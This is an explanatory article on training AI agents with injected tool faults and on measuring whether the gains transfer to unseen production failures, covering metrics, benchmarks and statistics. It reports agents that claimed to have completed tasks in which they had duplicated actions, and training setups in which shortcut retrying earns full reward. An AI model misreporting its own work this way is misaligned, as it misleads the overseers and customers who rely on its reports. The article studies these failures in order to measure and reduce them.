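# Measuring whether agents trained on injected faults cope with unseen production failures

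## What is fault injection in agent training, and what would count as transfer?

Fault injection means making part of a system fail on purpose to see how the rest copes. Engineers have long used it on conventional software, and some companies deliberately break parts of their live services to find weaknesses before customers do. In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied the idea to training agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools (such as a search function or a payment service) and reading the results. The tools in most training environments always work, but in real use they time out, reject valid requests and return old data. Some developers therefore break the training tools on purpose, hoping that their agents will cope better with the faults they meet after release. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese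 company Meituan built imperfections into the training environments of a very large model, with 560 billion parameters.

### An order to cancel

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent to cancel order 4417. The program that surrounds the agent's language model passes it the customer's message and a list of tools, including `get_order`, which returns an order's record, and `cancel_order`, which cancels the order and refunds the customer's card. When the model writes a tool call, the program executes it and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation so far and writes its next step. This loop runs until the model answers the customer without calling a tool. The step-by-step record of the run is called the trace. In a clean run, one with no fault injected, the trace shows that `get_order` returns the status "processing", `cancel_order` returns a confirmation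 and a refund of €40, and the agent tells the customer the outcome.

If `cancel_order` times out, the agent receives an error message instead of a confirmation. In *AgentRobustBench*, a test suite for tool-using agents, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a message that begins "Tool execution timed out after the configured request timeout." The agent can't tell from this message whether the cancellation went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built simulated services in which the same timeout message can appear in several situations. The request may never have run, it may have run but the reply was lost, or it may still be in progress and take effect 90 seconds later. Calling `cancel_order` again is right if the request never ran. Otherwise, the customer gets two refunds unless the shop's software guards against repeats. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability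 Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the same problem with a payment, where the charge succeeds but the response is lost, and a retry charges the customer again.

Another kind of fault produces no error message. For example, an order may have left the warehouse an hour ago, but `get_order` reads from an old copy of the database and still returns "processing". The record has all its usual fields, each with a plausible value, so the agent refunds the customer for goods that have already shipped.

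From here on, a *fault* is something that goes wrong in the tools or the environment, such as the timeout or the old record. An *agent error* is a wrong step by the agent itself, such as a second cancellation without checking the order. A *failure* is a task that ends wrongly, here with two refunds. Faults do not always lead to failures, and agents also make errors when every tool works. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with all three. A customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders, and the test environment injected rate-limit errors and corrupted fields. The agent verified the customer's identity, found both orders and obtained the customer's consent, but then started recommending desk lamps and never called the return tool.

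The timeout is an *explicit* fault, which the agent sees as an error. The old status is a *silent* fault, a normal-looking result that is wrong, old or incomplete. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, in 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials after an explicit error, compared with 58.8% after a silently corrupted value. The 58.8% overstates how often they noticed the corruption, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error channel more than to the content of what a tool returns. Because an explicit fault supplies a fixed cue, an agent in training can learn to react to that cue without learning anything about the situation behind it.

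### Two ways to train on faults

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples. Each update adjusts the model's weights so that the next piece of text in the example becomes a little more probable. To teach recovery, developers choose traces in which something breaks and the agent deals with it. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) produced more than 50,000 of these traces for *PALADIN*. They injected failures from seven error classes into existing traces, cut each trace at the point of failure, and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovers, with the corrective steps tagged. Their training objective is L = L_SFT + λL_rec, where L_SFT is the usual penalty for predicting the trace badly, L_rec is the same penalty applied only to the text after the recovery tags, and λ sets how much extra weight that text gets. In the shop, such an example might show the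 timeout, then a note to look the order up before trying again, then a call to `get_order`.

Whoever writes the example has to decide in advance what breaks and what the right response is. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* that corrections collected beforehand match the agent's mistakes less and less as training continues.

Reinforcement learning avoids written answers. The agent attempts tasks, a program scores how each attempt ended, and the update makes the actions in well-scored attempts more probable. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It runs the same task several times and gives run *i* the value

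A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the run's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update raises the probability of every action in a run with positive A and lowers it where A is negative, within a cap on how far any one update can go. All the actions in a run share the same A. The method has no way of telling which of them earned the reward, and Zhang and colleagues' complaint about plain reinforcement learning is that it reduces a rich record of what went wrong to a sparse negative number.

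Faults usually enter only some of the practice runs, because an agent that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Chen, Cai and colleagues put faults into at most half of the runs, and they raise the difficulty only once the agent does nearly as well with faults as without. When they put faults into every run instead, the agent scored 13.25% on a noisy food-delivery benchmark, compared with 21.50% for the full method and 16.00% for training without faults.

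The value of A also depends on how the runs are grouped. Suppose an agent attempts the cancellation eight times, four clean and four with a timeout. All the clean runs succeed and earn 1, while one of the timeout runs succeeds and three earn 0. Chen, Cai and colleagues compute A separately for clean and faulty runs. The clean runs all get A = 0, because their rewards are identical, and so contribute nothing to the update. The one recovery gets +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes on recoveries before applying reinforcement learning, pools all the runs. The recovery then gets +0.77, the same as each clean success, and the three failures get −1.29 each. Under either scheme, the update reinforces whatever the recovering run did after the timeout, whether it looked the order up first or simply called `cancel_order` again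 and happened to succeed.

### The training mix, the production mix and transfer

Q is the probability distribution of faults in training, and P is the distribution the agent meets in production. Each covers the type of fault, the wording of the message, which tool breaks, when in the task it breaks, whether the fault clears by itself, and what the fault did to the order behind the scenes.

Q can be very narrow. One experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) injected the same one-sentence message, that the current tool is not available, into up to 10% of tool calls. Q can also be broad and still differ from P by design. Dong and colleagues logged 177,700 tool returns while agents worked through nine public benchmarks, found 24,510 errors and sorted them into eight families. They then injected the eight families in equal proportions so that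 the agent would practise enough on the rare ones. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately harsh setting in which each call has a 60% chance of coming back undisturbed. The argument for wide variation comes from robotics, where engineers train controllers in simulators with randomized friction, masses and textures so that real conditions are less likely to fall outside what the controller has practised. Zhou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tools.

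Transfer is the gain that fault training brings under P. Let S_P(F) be the success rate, on production faults, of an agent F that trained with faults. Let S_P(C) be the rate of a control agent C: the same base model with the same method and amount of training, but no faults. Then

transfer = S_P(F) − S_P(C).

The same difference under the training mix Q, S_Q(F) − S_Q(C), is far easier to measure because the developer controls Q and can generate as many test runs as the budget allows.

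The control agent is needed because almost any training on tool use makes an agent better at using tools, including broken ones. Chen, Cai and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on a noisy retail benchmark. Training with faults raised its success rate to 36.4%, while training with the underlying algorithm on clean runs alone raised it to 31.8%. The remaining 4.6 points can be attributed to the faults, though part of that difference may be general skill, since the fault-trained agent also scored about one point higher on the clean version of the benchmark. Researchers therefore report the robustness gap between clean and faulty runs alongside raw success.

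*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) applies a similar control to fine-tuning, in a study of agents that take over a computer task after an earlier agent error. Training on recoveries raised the rate at which the model recognized the inherited error from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows raised it to 23.6%, so roughly a quarter of the gain can be achieved without recovery examples.

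### Why a gain on the training mix proves little

A proper control shows whether the faults in training caused the gain, but not what the agent learned from them. The agent's performance under P depends on what it learned.

Suppose two agents have trained on timeouts in the shop, and an injected timeout always means that the cancellation never ran. The retrying agent has learned to send the same call again when it sees the familiar timeout message. The checking agent has learned to call `get_order` first, and to cancel again only if the order is still open. The assumption about timeouts is realistic. In *Bench2Robust*, every injected explicit fault blocks the call and leaves the database untouched. In their tests, Zhou and colleagues intercept the agent's first tool call, return an error, and give full credit if the next call is the correct one. Under such rules, repeating the call is always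 safe. Both agents cancel the order once in every practice run and earn full reward, so their scores under Q are identical. If the reward shrinks as a run gets longer, as in *Bench2Robust*, training may even favour the retrying agent, because it skips the check.

In production the same sentence covers all of the situations that Li describes. The table follows 1,000 timeouts, with invented frequencies.

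| What happened to the first request | Timeouts | Retrying agent | Checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | 600 | one refund | one refund |
| It ran, and the reply went astray | 300 | two refunds | one refund |
| It is still under way | 100 | two refunds | two refunds |

Two agents that tied at 100% in training now succeed in 60% and 90% of cases. The retrying agent could do even worse if the shop's production timeout messages are worded differently from those in training. Without the cue it learned, it may not retry even in the 600 cases where retrying is right. The checking agent can also fail if `get_order` returns an old status, because it then sees "processing" after a successful cancellation and cancels again.

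Li measured these differences in nine recent models that were told to perform every action exactly once. When a request had run and only the reply was missing, the six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models did so in 18%. When the request was still under way, the frontier models duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because it had not yet taken effect and their check found no trace of it. Among agents that checked before retrying after a missing reply, duplicates occurred in 13.4% of cases where the lookup lagged behind events and in 0.8% where it was up to date.

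Li also proves that checking alone cannot close this gap. A request that seems to have failed may never run, or it may run after a long delay. Until the delayed request takes effect, every lookup returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that is sure to finish the job in the first case must eventually resend the request, so in the second case it will also resend it before the original takes effect, if the delay is long enough. The remedy is for the tool to support idempotency keys, which are labels that let the service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, duplicates of delayed requests fell from 61% to 9% in the four models tested. P therefore contains faults that training can do little about, except by teaching the agent to stop and ask a person, so a lack of improvement on those faults is weak evidence against the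 training.

An agent can behave differently under the same fault and still reach the same outcome. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs with the same injected fault can end the same way even though the agent had different information in each. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) measures this by replaying each of an agent's decisions in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent could observe. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the correct final state in 41 replays, but in 11 of them it had retried without any assurance that a retry was safe, and the original request happened not to have run.

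A better design of Q can expose some of this during training. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues note that indiscriminate retrying looks robust whenever faults clear by themselves, so they fix in advance what each episode requires. In some episodes a retry works, in others the agent must switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest no tool can complete the task and the agent should hand over to a person. An agent that only ever retries does badly on this mix. But the mix doesn't penalize retrying without checking whether the failed call took effect, because here too a call that returns an error never has, so the double refund cannot happen.

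## How is recovery from a fault scored?

Most recovery scores combine four success rates, which come from running both the fault-trained agent F and its control C on the same tasks with and without faults.

*Success under faults*, S_fault, is the share of faulted runs that end correctly. It is the rate that matters to the shop's customers, but it depends on the agent's ordinary skill as well as on its handling of faults. It also depends on how many tasks a fault leaves solvable, which *Bench2Robust* fixes in advance. The *recovery rate* tries to remove ordinary skill by counting only the tasks that the agent completes when nothing breaks, and asking what share of them it still completes with a fault. The *robustness gap* removes it by subtraction:

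G = S_clean − S_fault

Zhou and colleagues, who test many kinds of fault, average the faulted success rates before subtracting. They report the benefit of training as the *share of the gap closed*, which compares the trained model with one that learned by the same recipe from clean data:

share closed = (G(C) − G(F)) / G(C)

The numerator is a *difference-in-differences*. Written out, it is the gain under faults minus the gain on clean runs:

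[S_fault(F) − S_fault(C)] − [S_clean(F) − S_clean(C)] = G(C) − G(F)

On Chen, Cai and colleagues' noisy retail benchmark, training with faults added 4.6 points on faulty runs and about one point on clean runs, so the difference-in-differences is about 3.6 points.

A smaller gap does not have to mean better recovery. The success rates below are invented.

| Agent | Clean runs | Runs with faults | Gap | Share closed |
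|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 50% | 30 points | – |
| Cautious agent | 65% | 50% | 15 points | 50% |
| Skilled agent | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0% |

The cautious agent has closed half the gap, a difference-in-differences of +15 points, but it completes no more faulted orders than the control. It has narrowed the gap only by completing fewer ordinary orders, perhaps because it now hands the customer to a person at the first irregularity. The skilled agent has closed none of the gap but completes ten more faulted orders per hundred than the control. Most shops would be better off with the skilled agent, but a study that publishes only the gap, or only the share closed, would rank the cautious one higher, so readers need all four success rates.

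The average effect of a recovery step can also hide the harm it does. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a test that stops a run after a fault and continues it twice from the same state, once with a recovery step and once without. A rescue is a failure that the step turns into a success, and a harm is the reverse. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so 20 rescues and 12 harms in 100 runs give the same +8 points as 8 rescues and no harms. In the shop, resending a cancellation that was about to take effect on its own would be a harm.

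### The choice of tasks

The recovery rate also has a weakness, because the tasks counted for each agent depend on which ones it completes when there is no fault. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one compressed to 8 bits per weight and the other to 4, on twenty order-management tasks in which one tool call failed and an identical retry succeeded. Under one of the five prompts, the 8-bit version completed 19 tasks when there was no fault, and the 4-bit version completed 10. The comparison then produced three different results.

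| Tasks counted | 8-bit | 4-bit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own clean successes | 82.5% | 100% | −17.5 points |
| The nine tasks that both completed cleanly | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All twenty, with a clean failure scored as zero | 78.3% | 50% | +28.3 points |

The weaker version had the better recovery rate because its score excluded the tasks it found hard. Fault training that damages ordinary skill could inflate the recovery rate in the same way. Hu recommends using matched tasks for claims about recovery and the full set for decisions about deployment. The grader also accepted unevaluated expressions such as 200.0 * 0.5 where the prompt asked for a number, and the 8-bit version gave such answers far more often. Under strict grading of the same logs, it went from 28.3 points ahead to 15 points behind.

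### The final state, and how much it varies anyway

An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. In Li's experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action. Graders therefore inspect the environment. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained agents in a simulated back office and compared the records at the end of each run, field by field, with those a correct run would leave. For order 4417, a correct run leaves the order cancelled, €40 refunded and other customers' orders unchanged.

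Kraishan uses a different reference, a clean run of the same model on the same task. This avoids counting a model's inability to do the task as a failure to recover. The score is the share of the reference run's state fields that the faulted run reproduces, and only a perfect match counts as recovery.

The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use whose environments, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, run as local programs. The six models were grouped into three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a model from the same family that answers without long deliberation. Each model attempted each task twice under five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a silently corrupted value. This made 1,440 trials, and another 480 trials of one pair with an extra line in the prompt brought the total to 1,920.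 Each fault occurred once, and later calls behaved normally. In 226 trials the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool, and Kraishan excluded these trials.

Two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault injected, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning to 41.7% for three of the other models. The study's recovery rates are therefore better compared with 63.3% than with 100%. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched their fault-free reference, less than four points below that baseline. The rates for renamed parameters (59.2%) and corrupted values (60.4%) were also within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

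Kraishan scored whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. A language model was given one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there was a fault. Its judgments matched a human coder's in 85.9% of the trials that both had judged. Subtracting the 26.8% false-alarm rate reduces the detection rate from 91.3% to 64.5 points for explicit faults and from 58.8% to 32 points for silent ones.

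Measuring whether agents notice a problem cannot replace measuring whether they recover from it. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and in 55.7% of those in which they did not. These figures combine different fault types. Within a fault type, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed the problem, but the link weakened once the analysis also accounted for differences between models. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their sibling models and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no detectable difference in recovery.

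Checking only the final state also misses some errors. Agents missed 41% of the corrupted values, yet the end states were almost as good as after clean runs. This is because a wrong value that an agent only reads can change what it tells the customer without changing the database. If the shop's agent reads an old status and tells a customer that the parcel is still in the warehouse, every record stays correct. A test that includes silent faults therefore has to grade the agent's answer as well as the final state.

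### Whether the agent had any evidence

Suppose the agent changes a flight booking, the tool returns "success" without saving the change, and the agent tells the customer that the flight is booked. A score based on the outcome would be the same whether the agent never looked at the reservation or saw that it was unchanged and ignored that. The agent needs to learn to check the reservation in the first case and to believe what it finds in the second.

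*SSCBench* separates runs in which the agent saw evidence against false information before relying on it from runs in which it did not. Its 1,191 faulted runs come from five agents in simulated retail and airline services, and every test case offers some legitimate way to discover the fault before that point. For each run, the researchers recorded when evidence against the false information first appeared in the agent's conversation and when the agent first used that information. They analysed 141 runs with the false "success" message, and the agent relied on the message in 101 of them. It had seen the contradicting record beforehand in only 17 of the 101, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The 101 runs show how far the false information spread, but only the 17 support a claim that agents disregard evidence.

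Most of the difference between agents came from whether they checked the reservation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro never reread it and relied on the false message in all 30 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna saw the true record before making any claim in all 29 runs, and relied on the message once. When the researchers removed an interface prompt to read the reservation back, reliance on the false message rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. A training environment that contains such a cue could therefore produce high scores that disappear when the cue is removed.

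*SSCBench* also distinguishes three things that "recovery" can mean: avoiding the error, withdrawing it later, and undoing its effects. The agent had dropped the false claim by the end of 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence came late, but it still maintained the claim in 14 of the 17 in which the evidence came early. An agent that corrects itself has not necessarily undone the effects of its error, since the customer may already have acted on the false claim by leaving for the airport.

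### What a successful retry can hide

A retry can also reach the right final state by performing an action twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this in the program that surrounds a model. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed the same proposed actions through several versions of the program, which crashed or received repeated requests at chosen moments. The service that received the actions recorded every effect separately from the program's log, so the count included actions that the program had lost track of.

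Each of three simple versions of the program produced repeated effects in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request. The full version produced none. It gave each action an idempotency key, kept a durable log, and checked with the service after a crash to see whether the action had taken effect.

Xu then removed only that last step. There were still no repeated effects, so a test that counted only duplicates would give this version a perfect score. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the effect, the program could not determine what had happened. In the shop, the key would prevent a second refund, while the agent might still tell the customer that the cancellation had failed.

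Checking only the final state can miss duplicate actions. When the reply to a support-ticket update went missing, the simple versions executed the update twice in all 17 trials, but writing the same values twice can leave the ticket looking correct. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* also warns that a correct final state can follow redundant writes. Li therefore reports two scores. Task success requires the right effects to be in place at the end. Exactly-once success also requires that no action ran more times than it should have, so a double charge counts as a failure even if the agent later refunds one of the payments. When the surrounding program retried failed requests automatically, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%.

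Some tests leave out even more because they grade only the agent's next step after an error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) count repeating the call as the right response to a temporary error in their controlled tasks, but add that this is appropriate in practice only if repeating it is safe.

### Checking the procedure, and counting missing runs

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) grades both the final state and how the agent reached it. The agents work on a private installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. They must read some files, look through existing issues, create one specified issue, write a report, verify the result and return a short structured answer. *State completion* requires the correct issue and report, with everything else unchanged. *Full success* also requires the required reads, a genuine verification and a valid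 answer.

The two scores can differ widely. Of 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 reached the correct state without full success, and in 311 of those the agent had skipped required reads. One group of GPT-4.1 runs reached the correct state in all 32 clean runs with known outcomes but achieved full success in only 17, so even the clean-run score used to calculate a robustness gap depends on how success is defined. Gupta also wrote a second checking program that shares no code with the first. The two programs agreed on all 1,879 outcomes, but both read the same saved observations, so any error in collecting them would affect both.

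The main experiment compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder that the agent had another turn. Of 1,944 planned runs, 61 stopped early for technical reasons and four ended ambiguously. Leaving such runs out can bias a comparison, because an agent that struggles with a fault may run longer and have more chances to be cut off. Gupta instead calculates the lowest and highest results that the missing outcomes would allow.

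GPT-4.1 had 216 planned pairs, each with one advised and one reminded run of the same task under the same fault. Both outcomes were known in 188 pairs. The advised run did better in three of these, worse in one and the same in the rest, a difference of (3 − 1)/188, or +1.06 percentage points. In some of the 28 incomplete pairs, one outcome was known, which limits how much the pair could change the result. Across all 216 pairs, the difference would have been −10 pairs (−4.63 points) if every unknown outcome had favoured the reminded run, and +24 pairs (+11.11 points) if every one had favoured the advised run. It is therefore unclear whether advice helped GPT-4.1.

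These bounds cover the possible outcomes in these 216 pairs. Unlike a confidence interval, they don't account for how results might vary in a repeat of the same experiment, and they don't extend to other tasks. No outcomes were missing for GPT-4o mini, so both bounds equal a loss of 8.33 points from advice. That number is still uncertain because the 216 pairs come from only nine tasks, which belong to three families of incident. Gupta's test found that if advice had no effect, a difference this large would arise 1.6% of the time with the nine tasks as independent units and 25% of the time with the three families.

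### What a confidence interval has to cover

Results for a trained agent vary for at least three reasons: the test includes only some of the possible tasks, the same agent behaves differently from run to run, and a second training run would produce a different agent. An interval that leaves out any of these sources of variation is too narrow to support a claim about the training method.

Researchers can inject many faults into one task, so it is easy to count trials as if they were separate tasks. In a follow-up experiment with lost and delayed replies, Xu's simple versions repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. If every trial is treated as independent, the probability of such a result by chance is below 10⁻¹⁹. But the trials reuse 12 constructed cases, of which eight favoured the full version and four were ties. A test on the cases gives a probability of about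 0.008, and even that assumes the cases are independent. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of tasks from the old one thousands of times, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. Every draw has to keep all runs of a task together.

Repeated runs deal with the second source of variation. Woo and colleagues cite earlier work in which single-run scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. But adding more runs soon stops helping. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found on its own coding benchmark that repetition could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

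Running more tests on the same trained agents does not show how much results vary between training runs. Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model under tool faults in two ways, with the same random faults for every practice run in a group or with separately drawn faults for each run. When the whole comparison was run with three random seeds, the agents trained on shared faults did better by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. A team that trained only one pair of agents could have reported any of these numbers. The mean is 5.1 points, but a standard 95% interval calculated from the three differences alone runs from about −7 to +17.

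The same problem also arises outside fault recovery. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language fine-tuning, found that accuracy varied by up to 7.7 points across three training runs that differed only in their seed. That was more than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers had tested, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

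The three sources can be put into one approximate formula. For the difference between a fault-trained agent and its control, with M training runs of each, T tasks and K test runs per task, the standard error is

SE = √(σ_train²/M + σ_task²/T + σ_run²/(M·T·K))

where each σ is the spread of the difference due to that source. Take invented but plausible values of 4 points for training, 30 for tasks and 40 for runs. With one training run of each agent, 200 tasks and four test runs per task, the standard error is 4.7 points, and a 95% interval extends roughly nine points either side of the estimate. Ten times as many test runs reduce the standard error only to 4.5 points. Two more training runs of each agent reduce it to 3.2.

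## What makes a test fault unseen?

A success rate describes only the faults in the test set, however narrow its confidence interval. The case for fault training depends on how the agent handles faults it has never practised, but researchers use "unseen" for very different things. It can mean a familiar timeout with a reworded message, or a different kind of fault, such as an out-of-date order status when every practice fault was a timeout.

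The table orders seven kinds of novelty roughly by distance from training. In each row, the shop's agent was trained on timeouts of `cancel_order` with a single fixed message.

| What is new | Example | Success shows that | Success leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The message now reads "no response from upstream" | the agent does not need one exact sentence | it does more than retry after every error |
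| Timing | The timeout comes after the agent has cancelled another order | it can recover in the middle of a task | it could recover with less evidence than the test happened to supply |
| Task | The customer wants to cancel one order and keep another | recovery does not depend on a rehearsed sequence of steps | it would recognize the fault under a different message |
| Tool | `send_voucher` times out | the response carries over to another tool | it checks that a repeat is safe, if the test never penalizes one |
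| Fault type | `cancel_order` returns a rate-limit error | it copes with a fault it has not practised | it had to learn anything new, if the right response is the same |
| Fault family | `get_order` returns an old status and no error | it does more than react to error messages | it would cope with faults that another team designed |
| Source | The faults come from another company's records | the gain does not depend on one designer's habits | the gain would hold for a second outside source |

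An agent that succeeds on tests lower in the table may still fail those higher up. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) describes agents that choose tools by a familiar name or by position in the list. Such an agent can solve new tasks while the list stays the same, but it fails when someone renames a tool. In the paper's function-calling tests, interface changes not seen in training reduced accuracy by nearly 25%.

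Training on many interfaces does not necessarily remove the shortcut. Ordinary training scores each interface separately, so an agent can fit every variant it sees and still fail on a new kind of change. Tajdini and colleagues instead present each task with two versions of the tool list and penalize the model when it gives equivalent tools different probabilities, which recovered 10.5% of accuracy. By the same reasoning, 200 paraphrases of a timeout give an agent practice with only one kind of change.

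The effect of new wording may also depend on the training method. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning under reworded instructions and altered tool descriptions. It concludes that fine-tuned agents rely more on familiar symbols as training continues, while reinforcement learning keeps accuracy more stable. But with vaguer instructions, the last fine-tuned checkpoint kept about 95% of its accuracy and the last reinforcement-learning checkpoint about 82%, which fits that conclusion poorly. None of these changes was a fault, so the results give little evidence about how agents trained by either method would handle a reworded error message.

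Changing when a fault occurs can alter what the agent finds out before it acts, which is the distinction *SSCBench* draws. If the timeout comes just before a step in which the shop's agent looks up the order anyway, the agent will discover what happened even if it hasn't learned to check.

A new tool can change the right response to the same fault. Google's *Automatic retry configuration*, a guideline for software that calls its services, allows automatic retries only when repeating a request would not cause unintended changes. Repeating `get_order` is therefore safe, but repeating `cancel_order` may not be. A test that blocks every failed call cannot show whether the agent distinguishes between the two.

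Faults from a new source can be hard even when their type is familiar. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets to recognize malicious prompts, such as attempts to hijack an agent. On new prompts from the same datasets, the classifiers' AUC, the probability of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.997. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912, although the training data usually still included attacks of the same category. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, which means that prompts from each source have recognizable features.

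These were simple classifiers, not agents, but a team that writes a fault simulator also has habits, such as using a standard error format. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), which trains agents to diagnose and repair failed tool calls, acknowledges that its tests cover a limited set of designed failures. Real use may also involve changing tools, partial outages and noisy outputs.

### Cause, signal or response

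Whether a fault belongs to a new type depends on how faults are classified. HTTP, for example, has separate status codes for two common errors. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines 429 as the code a server sends when a client has made too many requests. A server sends 503 when it is temporarily overloaded or down for maintenance, according to the standard as quoted by Reschke on a web-standards mailing list. A classification by cause separates the two errors, because 429 concerns the client's behaviour and 503 the server's condition.

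Both 429 and 503 errors may carry a Retry-After header that states how long to wait, and waiting and retrying is often the right response to either. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* describes client libraries that handle the two identically. The Python version retries up to four times, starting with a delay of about one second, so an agent behind such a library may never see either error. If the agent does see them, it will have learned most of what it needs for 429 by training on 503. A study that trains on 503 and holds out 429 can therefore report success on an "unseen type" when little more than the status code is new.

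One code can also call for different responses. An older table for gRPC, a system that programs use to call one another, maps 429 to a code that covers both a user's exhausted quota and a full file system. Waiting may restore the quota, but a full disk usually stays full until someone clears it. According to gRPC's older documentation, no fixed list of retryable codes suits every application, because the same code can arise in different cases.

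Faults can instead be grouped by what the caller should do. gRPC's *Status Codes* separates three of its errors this way. The client should repeat the failed call for the first, restart a larger sequence of steps for the second, and not retry for the third until the system's state changes. Chen and colleagues' *Bench2Robust* also groups faults by response. Kraishan groups failures by signal, as loud or quiet, while Zhou and colleagues use four parts of the environment, such as what the agent observes and how the environment reacts to its actions.

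*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 385 defects from 40 open-source agent projects in three ways, using 34 fault types, 12 categories of symptom and 12 categories of root cause. Mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of the defects and outdated dependencies caused 21.9%. Many of the defects, such as failed installations, would stop an agent before it started. Because there are 34 types but only 12 symptoms, a test that holds out one type will often leave its symptom in training. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said that the classification covered the faults they had met, but this does not show which of the three groupings a test should use.

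A researcher should hold out a signal to test whether an agent depends on familiar messages, and a response to test whether it can work out a new course of action. One test cannot replace the other because the same message can call for different actions, as the shop's timeouts show.

### Holding out a type or a whole family

In a leave-one-type-out test, each type takes a turn as the unseen one. The procedure has five steps:

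1. Choose the classification and assign every fault to a type before training starts.
2. Divide the instances of each type into training and test cases, with different tasks, tools and message templates in each.
3. Train a control agent C without faults and an agent F_all with every type.
4. For each type k, train an agent F₋ₖ with every type except k. Replace the missing practice runs with runs of the other types, so that the agent does not simply train less.
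5. Run all three agents on the same test cases of type k.

Leave-one-family-out testing follows the same procedure, except that step 4 removes every type in a family at once, such as all errors that call for waiting. With eight types, a leave-one-type-out study needs ten agents: eight each trained without one type, one trained on all types, and one control. At three training runs per agent, that makes 30 runs. Fomin could train each simple classifier in minutes, but notes that the cost could be prohibitive when fine-tuning is expensive.

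In Fomin's data, leaving out an entire category of attack reduced accuracy by 2.6 points compared with leaving out one dataset at a time. Most categories barely changed, but accuracy on directly harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category closely resemble each other, so training on one had helped with the other. Accuracy on one dataset of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when the related datasets were also removed from training.

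A table of training type against test type can show such relations directly. To fill it in, the researcher trains a separate agent on each fault type and tests every agent on all types. The entries below are invented and show gains over the control in percentage points.

| Trained on | Rate limit | Overload | Lost reply | Old status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | +30 | +28 | −12 | 0 |
| Overload | +27 | +31 | −10 | +1 |
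| Lost reply | +18 | +17 | +35 | +4 |
| Old status | +2 | +1 | +9 | +25 |

Rate limits and overloads are almost interchangeable here, so an agent would probably score very well on a leave-one-type-out test that held out either one. Practice on either also makes the agent worse at handling lost replies, because it learns to repeat requests that may already have run. But practice on lost replies teaches the agent to look up the order before retrying, which still works after a rate limit because the agent finds the order open and tries again.

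### The transfer ratio

The *transfer ratio* expresses how much of the benefit remains when training omits the tested type:

R_k = [S_k(F₋ₖ) − S_k(C)] / [S_k(F_all) − S_k(C)]

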